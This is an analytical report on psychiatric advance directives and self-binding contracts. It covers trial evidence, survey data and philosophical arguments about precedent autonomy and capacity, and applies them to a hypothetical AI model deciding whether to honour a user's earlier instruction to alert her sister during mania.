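England and Wales have no provisions for self-binding. Scholten and colleagues describe a proposed workaround in which a patient asks in advance, in writing, to be assessed and admitted once particular symptoms appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that admission was necessary, using the request as part of their evidence.

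### What the trials found

Randomised trials have tested advance directives and crisis plans by comparing people who get help to make a plan with people who get ordinary care. Most of these trials count compulsory admissions, in which a hospital detains a patient under mental health law. Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of self-binding directives.

Henderson, Flood and colleagues reported the first encouraging result in 2004, in *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*. They recruited 160 patients from eight community teams in southern England, all with a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder and a hospital stay in the previous two years. Half were to make a joint crisis plan and half received information leaflets. Over the next 15 months, 13% of the plan group were compulsorily admitted or treated, against 27% of the leaflet group. Detained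 patients stayed about as long in either group, so the plans seem to have prevented some detentions without shortening the rest.

That result is based on 31 detained patients, and compulsory treatment was only a secondary outcome. Chance could explain the differences in the primary outcomes, which were admissions of any kind and time spent in hospital. Only 36% of eligible patients took part, and some of those who declined said nobody would take any notice of the plan.

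*Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of CRIMSON, a later and much larger trial of joint crisis plans at several English centres. The trial found no clear reduction in compulsory treatment compared with usual care, but patients with a plan got on better with their clinicians, as in the 2004 trial.

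In a US trial published in 2006, Swanson and colleagues tested whether help makes people more likely to complete a psychiatric advance directive. A trained facilitator took each patient through a structured conversation of 60 to 90 minutes, explaining how directives work and going over past treatment before discussing the patient's wishes for the future. *Psychiatric Advance Directives, a Possible Way to Overcome Coercion and Promote Empowerment* reports that this kind of help significantly raised completion rates.

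In France, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) used peer workers as facilitators. Peer workers are people with their own history of mental distress and psychiatric care whom services employ to support others. The study, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, recruited 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been compulsorily admitted in the past year. Over the following 12 months, 27% of the patients offered a peer worker were compulsorily admitted again, compared with 40% of the others. Those offered a peer worker also reported milder symptoms and a stronger sense of recovery.

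It is less clear that the documents themselves made the difference. Of the 196 patients offered a peer worker, 107 completed a directive, 29 used it in a crisis, and clinicians followed it in 22 cases. At the comparison group's rate, about 78 of the 196 would have had a compulsory admission, but only 53 did. That difference of 25 people is larger than the number of directives followed. The count of directives may be too low, since a third of the group missed the final interview, but some of the benefit probably came from discussing past crises with someone who had been through one.

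The effect also seems to be mostly on whether admissions were compulsory, since about as many patients were admitted in each group. In the comparison group, every admitted patient had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 of the 70 admitted patients in the peer-worker group had only voluntary ones.

In the newest trial, *Feasibility testing and preliminary trial of a crisis planning and monitoring intervention*, Johnson, Birken and colleagues (2025) recruited 80 patients towards the end of a compulsory stay in three areas of England. Those in the plan group were offered four planning sessions, then monthly check-ins for the rest of a year. Among patients with follow-up data, 26% of the plan group and 32% of the others were detained again within the year. The trial is too small to show whether the intervention works, and this difference could easily be chance. Johnson and colleagues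 had modelled the check-ins on a trial in Zürich, where a psychologist phoned patients every four weeks for two years. In that trial, 28% of the monitored patients had another compulsory admission, compared with 43% of those receiving standard care, but the result is hard to trust because more patients dropped out of one group than the other.

The newest meta-analysis of crisis plans seems to date from 2019. According to Tinland and colleagues, it combined five trials and found 25% fewer compulsory admissions than with usual care. That estimate depends on the Zürich trial, and without it the remaining reduction could be due to chance. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* still relied on the 25% figure in November 2024, although the five trials do not include the French one, which would probably strengthen the pooled result.

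Broader reviews are less favorable. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* describes a meta-analysis of six trials of shared decision-making, such as crisis plans, that found only a weak link with fewer compulsory admissions. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, a review from December 2024, looked at hospital admissions in general. Two studies found that help with treatment planning did better than the comparison, and nine found no significant difference. Small trials often miss real effects, so those nine results do not show that planning is ineffective. The review's findings do fit the English and French trials, where the effect on compulsory admissions was clearer than the effect on admissions overall.

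### Why the results differ

The 2004 trial and CRIMSON used nearly the same plan but had different results, which *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes to the clinicians. In 2004, a senior nurse whom most of the teams knew ran the planning meetings, and most clinicians participated actively. In CRIMSON, the facilitators were more junior and unknown to the teams, and many clinicians did not take part. Johnson and colleagues add that patients and staff in CRIMSON rarely referred to the plans after making them.

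This explanation is plausible, though people proposed it after they knew the results. It is also possible that the 160-patient trial's result on a secondary outcome was due to chance and that the larger trial came closer to the truth. A Dutch trial provides some support for involving clinicians. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) reports that courts ordered admission for 10% of patients who made a plan with a clinician, 16% of those who made one with a patient advocate, and 26% of those with no plan. The French peer workers got good results without being clinicians, but they also helped patients share the directive with their psychiatrist, so the people who would have to act on it had a chance to see it first.

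The results may also vary by patient. Black people in England face much higher detention rates than white British people, and Lasalvia and colleagues report that joint crisis plans in CRIMSON were more cost-effective for Black participants than for white or Asian ones. Distrust of services can make someone keen to have a directive but unwilling to discuss the bad experiences it should include.

### Why so few people finish one

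Many patients say they want a directive, but few have one, partly because patients and professionals lack knowledge about them. Writing one also takes effort. Scholten and colleagues found that patients need help to understand their options, cope with memories of earlier crises and get the finished document to the right people. Clinicians may lack the time to help and often cannot charge for it.

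In the French trial, 55% of patients offered help from a peer worker wrote a directive, compared with 7% of the comparison group, who received full information about directives and were free to write one. Trusted Contact is far quicker to set up than a directive, but users who must discover the setting themselves are closer to the comparison group's situation.

Some people choose not to plan in advance. Several patients who turned down the 2004 trial thought they were unlikely to become ill again, and the professionals and patients whom van Melle and colleagues interviewed mentioned a lack of motivation or insight. This is a problem for any scheme based on advance consent, because people who have recovered enough to plan well may also feel well enough to believe they do not need a plan.

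### Do people want to bind themselves?

The largest survey on self-binding comes from the UK. In October 2017, the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people with a self-reported diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. Gergel and colleagues report that 77% thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against.

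The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 respondents gave. Among the 463 supporters, 89% said that their thinking or decisions become distorted when they are ill. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 65 opponents, half had practical worries about writing the document or putting it into effect. Twenty-six of the 65 said that their thinking can still be valid during an episode, and the same number objected for reasons such as loss of control or of rights. A survey cannot settle the philosophical question of whether supporters are right to put the views they hold when well above those they hold when ill, but outsiders clearly did not press the idea on them.

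These numbers should be discounted somewhat. Only 5.6% of the mailing list responded, including carers, who had their own questionnaire, and people with strong views on advance planning were presumably more likely to respond. Most of those who gave reasons were white British women, and about two-thirds had a degree or diploma. The question also opened with "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which nudges the reader towards yes, although the researchers say they meant it to stimulate critical thinking. Van Melle and colleagues cite a lower figure from the same survey, 69%, for people who favoured a self-binding clause in their own directive. That figure may be lower simply because it is easier to approve of self-binding in general than to choose it for oneself.

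The survey suggests that self-binding appeals at least as much to people who have experienced compulsion as to those who haven't. Among respondents who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of opponents.

The survey question was whether the contents of a care plan should be respected even if the person "no longer agree[s] with it during an episode of illness", and it mentioned neither hospitals nor force. A message to a sister fits that description quite well. Some respondents may have had something equally mild in mind. If so, the survey overstates support for compulsory treatment but not for arrangements like Ana's.

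### Living with a self-binding directive

Most people who answer questions about self-binding have never tried it. Van Melle and colleagues looked for people who had, and interviewed seven Dutch patients with a legally enforceable directive, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient said they never become dangerous enough for an ordinary compulsory admission, but that the directive lets clinicians act anyway. Ana has the same problem, because her money would be gone before she became dangerous enough.

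Another patient used the directive to rule out a hospital where they knew too many people. Such details make up much of what patients want from these documents, but are easy to overlook in a debate about autonomy.

Several interviewees also said that a directive permitting compulsory care can make that care unnecessary. When a patient starts to refuse help, a clinician or relative can show them what they wrote, and some patients then accept treatment voluntarily. According to the policy expert, having the directive was enough for some people to continue treatment at home.

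Potthoff and colleagues heard similar hopes in Germany, where they interviewed 17 patients, relatives and professionals and held a group discussion with five researchers. One patient recalled a manic episode when the patient's colleagues tried and failed to arrange a legal guardian. "I really destroyed a lot of things", said the patient, who often wished they had succeeded. Patients and relatives tended to see early admission as help, even if it was involuntary, but were more critical of early forced medication. Another patient disputed the idea of a crisis as a single event, saying that it builds up over two or three weeks through meetings with other people that either calm things down or make them worse.

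Scholten and colleagues found much the same practical failures in all three countries they compared. Sometimes nobody could find the directive during the crisis, or the police and the hospital did not know what it was. The person named in it was unavailable, or the chosen hospital had no free bed. People disagreed about what an instruction meant, or about whether the patient still had capacity when the first signs appeared. Some directives were years out of date. Patients felt let down when their directive was not followed, which could damage the trust that writing it had built.

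Philosophers worry whether an earlier self may bind a later one, but the people in these studies seldom raised that question. They may have had more urgent concerns. They may also have been an unusually contented group, since van Melle and colleagues found their patients through the professionals who treated them, and three of the seven worked in mental health services. Patients whose directive had gone badly wrong would be hard to reach this way. The agreement between countries is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams that ran the separate studies wrote the comparison together.

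### From paper to software

A phone is easier to find in a crisis than a paper document. In 2024, Pendse and colleagues proposed a *digital psychiatric advance directive* as part of their case for affirmative consent. It would hold the user's close contacts, legal proxies and treatment plans. Health providers could open it when the user signalled a crisis or was incapacitated, much as paramedics can read a medical ID on a locked phone. Most of the proposal, however, is about data. Before a person used an app, the app would check the directive for what data it was allowed to collect.

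Pendse and colleagues want users to be able to reverse their choices, so their proposal is not a Ulysses contract, despite its name. They suggest using smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, to apply any change of preference across services. If Ana changed her preferences at 2 a.m., such a system would presumably act on the change faster than any clinician could. The proposal leaves open what a standard form should contain, and nobody seems to have tested one with patients.

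In *The Agony of Opacity* (December 2025), Pendse, Gergle and colleagues make a proposal that is closer to Ana's case. They suggest that chatbots offer a "prosocial" advance directive to users who start to talk about their mental health. The chatbot would ask users what behaviour might show that they are in crisis, what helps them, and who they are close to. If a user's later messages suggested psychosis, the chatbot could question their beliefs more firmly or encourage them to talk to someone they trust.

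This would use what Ana knows about her own illness, which Trusted Contact cannot do. But the chatbot would talk only to Ana and would not message her sister, so a user who ignored the suggestion would be on their own. The timing is also a weakness. The paper reports that many people first turn to a chatbot for support when they are already in intense distress, and distress makes it harder to take in and reflect on new information. It would be better to ask weeks earlier, during an ordinary task, if users put up with it. The paper acknowledges that extra steps might drive users away and calls for interviews to find out. Its argument for the design is not backed by a trial.

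### What carries over to Ana's message

The 25% reduction is not evidence that an alert from a chatbot would work. The patients in the trials had serious diagnoses, most had recently been in hospital, and they made their plans with people who stayed involved. Their plans were for treatment that clinicians could provide, whereas Ana's sister could only phone and perhaps drive over.

Compulsory admission would be an odd measure of a message's success. The message might prevent a detention if the sister persuaded Ana to see her psychiatrist. It might also lead to one if the sister found Ana in a worse state than expected, and Ana might later be glad she was detained. A useful trial would record whether the contact person got through, what harm followed, how many messages were false alarms and whether users, once well, wanted to keep the arrangement.

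The finding that patients and staff forget their plans applies more directly, and here software has an advantage over paper. Ana's instruction is stored in the same system that can detect her payments and sleepless nights, so nobody has to remember or find it. But disagreements over wording would remain. A clinician who helped write "large payments" would know roughly what she meant, while an assistant that has only the phrase would have to guess whether a new laptop counts.

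An assistant could help with that by asking the questions a facilitator asks, at any hour and for as long as Ana liked. This might get more people to finish a plan, since lack of time and help is a large part of the problem. But it would be rash to expect the French results, because the patients there met someone who had been ill themselves, and that may have been what helped.

If the explanation for CRIMSON's disappointing result is right, the people who must act on a plan, in Ana's case her sister, should also have a say in it. Even the acceptance that Trusted Contact requires is closer to signing a plan than to negotiating one. In a half-hour phone call, her sister could say what she is prepared to do at 2 a.m. and perhaps mention that Ana also stops answering calls when she is getting ill.

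Johnson and colleagues also offered their patients the chance to write or record a "message to future self", which would suit an assistant well. Ana's assistant could show her such a message before it sent anything to her sister. In the Dutch interviews, a reminder of this kind was sometimes enough to change a patient's mind.

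## Whether an earlier decision should govern a later one

Ana's assistant has an instruction from a calm afternoon to message her sister and a 2 a.m. order not to. The case for following the older one rests on *precedent autonomy*, the claim that respecting a person's autonomy includes following choices they made before losing capacity. Its best-known defender is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, and Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, gives the version that fits Ana most closely. Applied to her, the argument runs:

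1. Ana had decision-making capacity when she gave the instruction.
2. Her instruction was about the situation she is in now.
3. She now lacks the capacity to decide whether her sister should get the message.
4. When a decision someone made with capacity conflicts with one they make without it, the capable decision outranks the other.
5. So the instruction stands, and the assistant should send the message.

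The argument also assumes, as Dworkin acknowledges, that Ana at 2 a.m. is the same person who gave the instruction, and that she did not change her mind while she still had capacity. Dworkin and most of his critics were writing about dementia, from which people do not recover. Ana will probably be well again in a few weeks, which changes the strength of almost every objection.

### Whether Ana decided about this

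The first premise is the easiest to grant, because doctors and courts presume that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth stress this presumption in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020). It supports Ana's instruction, but it also applies to her at 2 a.m., so anyone who wants to send the message has to establish premise 3.

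Gergel and colleagues mention a Louisiana law that requires a clinician to certify a person's capacity to write an advance directive for mental health treatment, but not for physical treatment. They think this suspicion is misplaced, because studies suggest that people with bipolar disorder tend to understand their illness well between episodes. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023), a review of 50 articles, describes a subtler concern that people may bind themselves under pressure from relatives or doctors, or because they have absorbed a low opinion of the mentally ill. Nobody pressed Ana, but she could have made the arrangement at the tail end of a depression, when she thought badly of herself, without anyone there to notice.

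For the second premise, Dworkin requires evidence of an actual past decision that anticipated the person's present circumstances, and he does not accept a guess about what they would have wanted. Both he and his main critic, the law professor Rebecca Dresser, discuss the case of Earle Spring, a senile but conscious man of 78 who needed dialysis. A Massachusetts court allowed doctors to stop it after his wife and son said that he would have wanted this. In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), Dresser objects that the court cited no clear evidence of his earlier wishes, and that he had accepted dialysis for months while apparently competent. By Dworkin's standard, an assistant could not appeal to precedent autonomy if it had only inferred from ten years of Ana's messages that she would want her sister to know.

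Ana did make a decision, but she never mentioned that she might object later, so it is doubtful that the decision covered her protest. Read narrowly, her instruction applies only to a night when she is too busy or too elated to think of calling her sister. Someone who favors following the instruction despite her protest could reply that Ana knows people often refuse help during a manic episode, and that there is little point in preparing for one if a single objection undoes the preparation. That reading is reasonable, but it is still a guess about what she meant, which she could have made clear by adding "even if I tell you not to."

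Dresser also doubts that people can decide well about a future state. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) cites research on *affective forecasting*, the prediction of one's own feelings, which shows that people often overestimate how much illness or injury will harm their wellbeing. Many adapt and enjoy their lives more than healthy people expect. This is a serious problem for a dementia directive, because the person writing it has never had dementia. Ana has been manic before, so her forecast of the illness is about as well informed as it can be. She has less idea how it would feel to have software report her to her sister, because that has never happened to her.

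### What Ana must have lost

Medicine treats capacity as specific to one decision at one time, but Dworkin has a broader kind of capacity in mind. On his account, autonomy makes people responsible for shaping their lives according to their own character and convictions. They keep the right to autonomy as long as they have the general ability to do this, even if they handle some decisions badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, his 1993 book *Life's Dominion* holds that losing decision-making capacity is not enough by itself for the earlier self's decisions to govern.

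Premise 3 is therefore harder to establish on Dworkin's theory than in a clinic. Someone who should not sign a loan agreement tonight may still be running her own life. In an endnote, Dworkin discusses patients who drift in and out of lucidity and want different, even contradictory, things each time. He denies that they have the capacity for autonomy "periodically", because that capacity is the ability to structure a continuing life. Ana differs from these patients because she wants much the same things whenever she is well, and mania only interrupts. But it is far from obvious that three bad nights count as an interruption in Dworkin's demanding sense.

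The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks Dworkin conflates the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values in a complicated world. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that people with Alzheimer's disease can keep the first ability after losing the second. A woman may still care about her family, or believe in helping others, while her failing memory leaves her too confused to do much about either. Jaworska thinks the woman's present values then have authority over her treatment, even against an earlier wish not to live with dementia, and that her carers should help her act on them.

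Ana values things at 2 a.m., so on Jaworska's view, the assistant can't dismiss her order as a symptom. But that doesn't mean it should obey. If Ana still cares about paying her rent and has only lost track of how tonight's spending will affect it, helping her act on her own values might mean sending the message. If she now cares more about being free of her family than about being solvent, it would mean not sending it. The assistant would have to work out which is true by talking to Ana when she wants it to stop asking.

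Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher, sets an even lower standard. As the encyclopedia describes her view, a key point of autonomy is exercising one's own will, so a person who can make choices has a claim to have them respected. Dworkin's defenders answer that acting on convictions matters more than having preferences. Shiffrin was writing about permanent dementia and might treat a passing episode differently. If Shiffrin's view did apply to mania, Ana could never arrange to be protected from her own choices, because she can still give orders however ill she is.

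### Why the capable decision might outrank the other

To support the fourth premise, Dworkin first asks why anyone should respect other people's choices. He rejects the popular answer that people know their own interests best as inadequate, because we also respect choices that people admit are bad for them, as many smokers admit about smoking. He prefers the idea that autonomy lets people live by their own values. Someone who cares about the shape of their whole life will also care about the part they will be unable to direct, so their authority should extend to that part.

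Dworkin tests this view on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. In one version, the man is dying, in his right mind, and pleads for blood. Dworkin would give it to him because he has changed his mind. In another, the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he will be appalled if he recovers and learns that he had one. Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would then violate his autonomy. The man wants the transfusion in both versions, but Dworkin holds that a later wish can cancel a decision he made while competent only if he is still competent when he expresses it.

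Many people would give the deranged man blood anyway. Dworkin accepts that refusing a plea for life may be inhumane and that there may be other good reasons to give in, but he insists that acting on those reasons goes against the person's autonomy. Premise 4 therefore only ranks two decisions by the same person. It does not settle whether something else, such as cruelty or danger, outweighs both.

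In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin also distinguished two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* concern how life feels, and they end when the feeling is no longer possible. *Critical interests* concern whether what one cares about comes true, even if one isn't there to feel it. The encyclopedia's example is a sailor who wants his wooden boat preserved. It makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. At 2 a.m. Ana has an experiential interest in staying up, because she feels wonderful. Her critical interests probably include keeping her home.

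In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that a patient's present interests should take priority over their earlier decision. In her view, a patient who can no longer value having made the decision themselves gains nothing when others honour it, and may suffer for it. She argues that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life.

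This is a strong argument about dementia, but in Ana's case it may well lead to the same result as Dworkin's. Dresser counts recovery among a patient's present interests if the patient could regain a higher level of functioning. Ana can, and she will then have to live with whatever she bought, so on most such nights the message would serve the present interests Dresser wants to protect.

The two theories still differ in what they permit. Dworkin's theory requires Ana's instruction, while on Dresser's standard her interests could justify a message she never asked for. That would suit any company that wanted to contact relatives on its own judgement. But Dresser's standard also protects Ana in a way that Dworkin's theory does not. If she and her sister had fallen out badly since she gave the instruction, and a message would only make things worse, Dresser's standard would give the assistant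 a reason not to send it.

### Whether it is the same Ana

Dresser's more radical objection draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit. On what she calls his Complex View, identity over time is a matter of degree and depends on how strongly memories, intentions, beliefs and desires connect one stage of a life to another. If an illness destroys most of these connections, the patient may be a different person from the one who wrote the directive. In that case, Dresser sees no particular reason why the earlier person, rather than anyone else, should decide the patient's fate. Dworkin admits that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if identity did not survive dementia, though he believes it does.

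Others have tried to keep the earlier self's authority without relying on a single continuing person. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock propose that when someone ceases to be a person, the earlier person keeps something like a property right over the body and mind left behind, much as people have a say over their own corpse. Jeff McMahan thinks that identity may survive, but that the concern one stage of life should have for another weakens as the psychological ties between them weaken. He still sides with the earlier self when the later one is no longer a person. Neither Buchanan and Brock's proposal nor McMahan's conclusion supports Ana's instruction, because both apply only to someone who is no longer a person, and Ana is plainly still a person when she is manic.

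Her instruction does not need that help. At 2 a.m. she remembers giving it, knows who her sister is and can predict how her sister will react. These are the connections that Parfit's view counts. Her usual desires will probably return within weeks as well. One person in Gergel and colleagues' survey wrote "I'm a different person" about being depressed or manic, but gave this as a reason to keep to the care plan. If manic Ana were somebody else, she would be spending another woman's savings. The identity objection would strengthen the well Ana's case for intervening, since people may protect their property from others.

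### Which Ana is the real one

Many supporters of Ulysses contracts make a weaker claim than Parfit's. They say there is one Ana, but only the well Ana expresses what she really wants. Stephenson and colleagues found this appeal to the authentic self in 18 of their 50 articles. Theo van Willigenburg and Patrick Delaere, for example, argue that a Ulysses contract protects long-held desires that fit a person's deeper values from passing desires that do not. In the dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), Spellecy defends Homer's original bargain as protecting Ulysses' autonomy and his plans for the future, but concedes that the modern psychiatric version differs in ways that need further justification.

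Lundahl and colleagues reply that nobody has a reliable way to tell which of two conflicting desires is authentic. Assuming that it is always the one in the contract takes for granted what the argument was meant to prove. People's values change, and a destructive wish can be as much a person's own as a sensible one. They suspect that appeals to the real self are often disguised paternalism, in which others think a choice is bad for the patient and so decide that the patient doesn't really want it.

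One of Gergel and colleagues' respondents lends some support to this objection. This person enjoys mania, feels productive during it and regards depression as the destructive part of the illness, but expects a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both. A theory that uses diagnosis to decide which self is real would overrule this person's view even when they are well. *Advance Directives*, an article on dementia, adapts the philosopher John Christman's account of authenticity as *non-alienation*, in which a desire is authentic, roughly, if the person would not disown it on reflection. This at least ties the test to the individual. But someone has to apply it while the person cannot reflect, and so has to predict what the person will think later.

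People can defend following Ana's afternoon instruction without appealing to authenticity. If she lacks capacity, premises 3 and 4 already explain why that instruction should govern. If she has capacity, claiming that she doesn't really mean what she is saying would let others override almost any choice they disliked.

### Why later gratitude is a weak justification

Ana's assistant has to decide tonight whether to send the message, when it can only predict whether she will thank it in a month. Even if her thanks would show that sending it was right, a prediction of thanks is unreliable, because people can predict gratitude for nearly anything they already want to do.

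The intervention may also produce the gratitude. In *The Impossibility of Regret*, Blumenthal-Barby describes R. Jay Wallace's example of a teenage girl who has a child. As an adult she cannot regret the decision, because she loves the child, but her love resulted from the decision and so is poor evidence that it was wise at the time. Similarly, once Ana's sister has cancelled a week's work and slept on the sofa, Ana might find it hard to say, or even think, that she wished nobody had called. Being treated could also change what she thinks of treatment.

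In Dworkin's example of a Jehovah's Witness, if the man begs for a blood transfusion while in his right mind, Dworkin would give it to him even if everyone were sure he would be appalled tomorrow. If certain regret does not justify overriding a capable choice, predicted regret cannot be what justifies overriding the same plea when the man is deranged. For Dworkin, the predicted regret only confirms that he had not changed his mind before he lost capacity.

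The philosopher Eric Chwang defends consent given after the event. He answers the worry that hindsight distorts how people judge what they suffered by arguing that such distortion is not unique to later consent. Even if it were more common in later consent, he would not rule out such consent in principle. He may be right about bias, but his argument doesn't help someone who has to act before the consent is given.

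A real case shows why the idea remains attractive. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the story of J.S., a research patient whom Morton Winston and colleagues described in 1982. J.S. had consented to a trial of an experimental drug but refused while he was ill. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override the refusal, and the unit withdrew him. Back on his antipsychotic medication, he learned what had happened and begged for another chance. His plea is about the best possible basis for a new advance consent, because he was capable of deciding when he made it and knew exactly what he would say when ill. It doesn't show that the lawyer was wrong at the time. Ana's thanks would likewise come too late to authorise the first message, but would be a good reason to send the next one.

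### When Ana is capable and has changed her mind

If Ana is instead well, is only moving house, and no longer wants her sister involved in her money, premise 3 is false and Dworkin's argument supports her latest order. The philosopher Zak Kopeikin notes that in *Life's Dominion* a competent person's present autonomy overrides their earlier choice. According to Kopeikin, Jennifer Radden, who wrote *Second thoughts* (1994) about revoking decisions over one's own future, agrees that binding oneself is a central expression of autonomy but counts changing one's mind as another.

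Some writers would nevertheless hold a capable person to the earlier choice, partly because healthy people bind themselves all the time. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) describes how promises help build a person's agency by narrowing their later options. Someone who has promised to pick up a friend, for example, cannot spend the afternoon reading instead. It would be odd to deny people with a psychiatric diagnosis the power to bind themselves. But the friend has a claim on the promise because they are waiting to be picked up, whereas Ana's assistant loses nothing if she changes her mind, and her sister never heard of the arrangement.

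Ana could give her sister a claim by promising to let the message through. Parfit describes a similar case, which Dresser also discusses. A young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she must think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later he asks her to consent. Parfit finds it plausible for her to believe that this older man cannot release her from a promise she made to the younger one. Dresser wonders why she should stay loyal to someone who no longer exists when her living husband has so much at stake. The older Russian has changed his politics, as people do, and is not ill. A rule that put his younger self's decision first would let anyone at 25 overrule their own choices in middle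 age.

The more practical argument is that an alert does the most good early in an episode, before the money has gone, when Ana is also most likely to have capacity. Gergel and colleagues list several proposals for dealing with this. Some would enforce a directive regardless of capacity, and others would go by the level of risk or the person's long-term values. Another treats capacity as something people lose by degrees, so a directive could gain force as capacity declines. But most of the people they surveyed seemed to assume that lost capacity was the only reason for overriding their wishes, so these proposals would bind people more than most respondents seem to want.

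Stephenson and colleagues report an older objection, based on John Stuart Mill's view that a contract to become a slave is void because it gives up the liberty that makes a contract valid. They note that the objection seems to count only against directives that override a refusal made by someone who has the capacity to decide. It is hard to apply to one text message, which leaves Ana free to do everything else she had planned for the night.

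### The case against binding in borderline personality disorder

Lundahl and colleagues examine the harder case in people with borderline personality disorder, who go through repeated crises with rapid changes of emotion and strong impulses to harm themselves but generally keep their decision-making capacity. In two earlier studies in Stockholm, the same team found that some of these patients came to emergency units and agreed to admission only if it was compulsory, because they did not trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. Swedish mental health law makes no provision for such an arrangement.

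A psychiatrist has an obvious reason to agree to such a request. If the patient goes home and dies, the authorities will ask why the hospital did not detain them. Lundahl and colleagues reply that "better safe than sorry" assumes detention is safe. They find no evidence that hospital admission protects these patients from suicide, and some reason to fear that it makes them less able to cope with the next crisis. They admit that nobody knows whether a single night's detention does the same harm.

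They conclude that compulsory care requires both good reason to believe that the patient lacks capacity and a clear benefit, whatever the patient agreed to earlier. Under this rule, advance consent has no effect, because the hospital may detain the patient without a contract if both conditions hold, and may not detain the patient even with one if either fails. Anyone who thinks a person's own request should count for something will find the rule too strict, though it is easier to defend when a mistake means physical restraint or forced medication.

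The paper takes no position on other diagnoses, though it suggests that Ulysses contracts may be applicable in mania, when people can lose capacity. Its concern about coping might still apply when an AI messages a relative, since a user whose sister turns up at every crisis gets less practice at ringing her. But being rung by a relative is very different from being locked in a ward, so the evidence about hospitals is of little use in judging it.

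### The disability rights objection

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities would reject premise 3. According to Gergel and colleagues, the committee's General Comment No. 1 describes mental capacity as a "highly controversial" concept that depends on social and political contexts. The committee holds that denying people legal capacity because of impaired decision-making is discriminatory and violates their right to equal recognition before the law. It wants states to abolish capacity assessment and involuntary treatment. On this view, Ana's 2 a.m. order has the same legal standing as anyone else's, and a diagnosis is no reason to rank it below an earlier order.

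There are good arguments for the committee's conclusion. Healthy people make disastrous purchases at 2 a.m. without anyone testing their capacity, and Dworkin himself defends the freedom of competent adults to make poor investments. Some survey respondents also agreed with the committee. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions.

But the committee also says that everyone with a disability has the right to plan in advance, and India and parts of Australia have since written advance decisions into their mental health laws. This right seems to offer little if any later objection cancels the plan. Ana was also using her legal capacity when she gave her instruction that afternoon, so ignoring it also sets aside a decision by a person with a disability. Without some idea of capacity, the only obvious way to choose between her decisions is to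 take the latest, which is the one she was trying to guard against.

In Gergel and colleagues' survey, most of the respondents who explained their views disagreed with the committee about capacity, because they regarded their own thinking during an episode as distorted. One, who gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me". The committee can answer that a majority cannot sign away the rights of people who see their illness differently. That is right, and it is a good reason not to impose such directives on anyone, but a much weaker reason to forbid them to people who ask for one.

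### What a short message needs

If Ana never objects, the assistant needs only premises 1 and 2 to justify sending the message: she was capable when she consented, and she meant her consent to cover a night like this. Her capacity that night does not matter, because there is no later decision to override. The UN committee's objection would also have little force, since Ana chose the two events that together trigger the message, and nobody has to assess her mind to see that they have happened.

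Once she objects, the assistant also needs premises 3 and 4, just as a hospital does before it treats her by force. If a hospital wrongly decides that she lacks capacity, she may lose her freedom and receive drugs she does not want. If the assistant makes a similar mistake, she has an awkward phone call and loses some privacy, but she can still spend her money, stay up and refuse to answer the door. It therefore seems reasonable to accept more doubt about her capacity before sending a message than before treating her, but not to send it when she probably has capacity.

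Unlike detention, the intrusion of a message cannot be ended, because the user's sister cannot unlearn what she has read. Doctors can stop a treatment halfway, and a court can order a patient's release, although neither gives back the lost days. The sister may also call a doctor, who may arrange an assessment, so whether the intrusion stays small depends partly on someone who has never agreed to the arrangement.

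The wording of the message needs as much justification as the decision to send it. "Ana asked me to tell you if she stopped sleeping. Could you ring her?" discloses little beyond what her sister would learn from a phone call. A message listing her payments would disclose far more. Ana never decided whether her sister could hear about the money, so the assistant can't rely on precedent autonomy to mention it, even if Ana has lost capacity tonight.

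## How a loss of capacity is judged

Once Ana has told the assistant not to write to her sister, the case for writing anyway depends on whether she has lost the capacity to make that decision. Doctors and courts in England and Wales judge capacity using the test in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*.

### The four-part test

Cardiff University's *Mental capacity* explains that the law presumes capacity, so anyone who thinks Ana lacks it must show that she cannot do at least one of four things: understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. The cause must be an impairment of the mind or brain or a disturbance in how it works, though this can be temporary. A court decides on the balance of probabilities, which means whether incapacity is more likely than not.

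Capacity is specific to one decision, so the question is only whether Ana can decide tonight if the assistant should contact her sister. The Act counts the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision as relevant information. Ana would have to understand that she has hardly slept, that she chose these signs herself, and that she may spend a lot more money if nobody steps in. She would also have to understand that her sister may worry, turn up or call a doctor.

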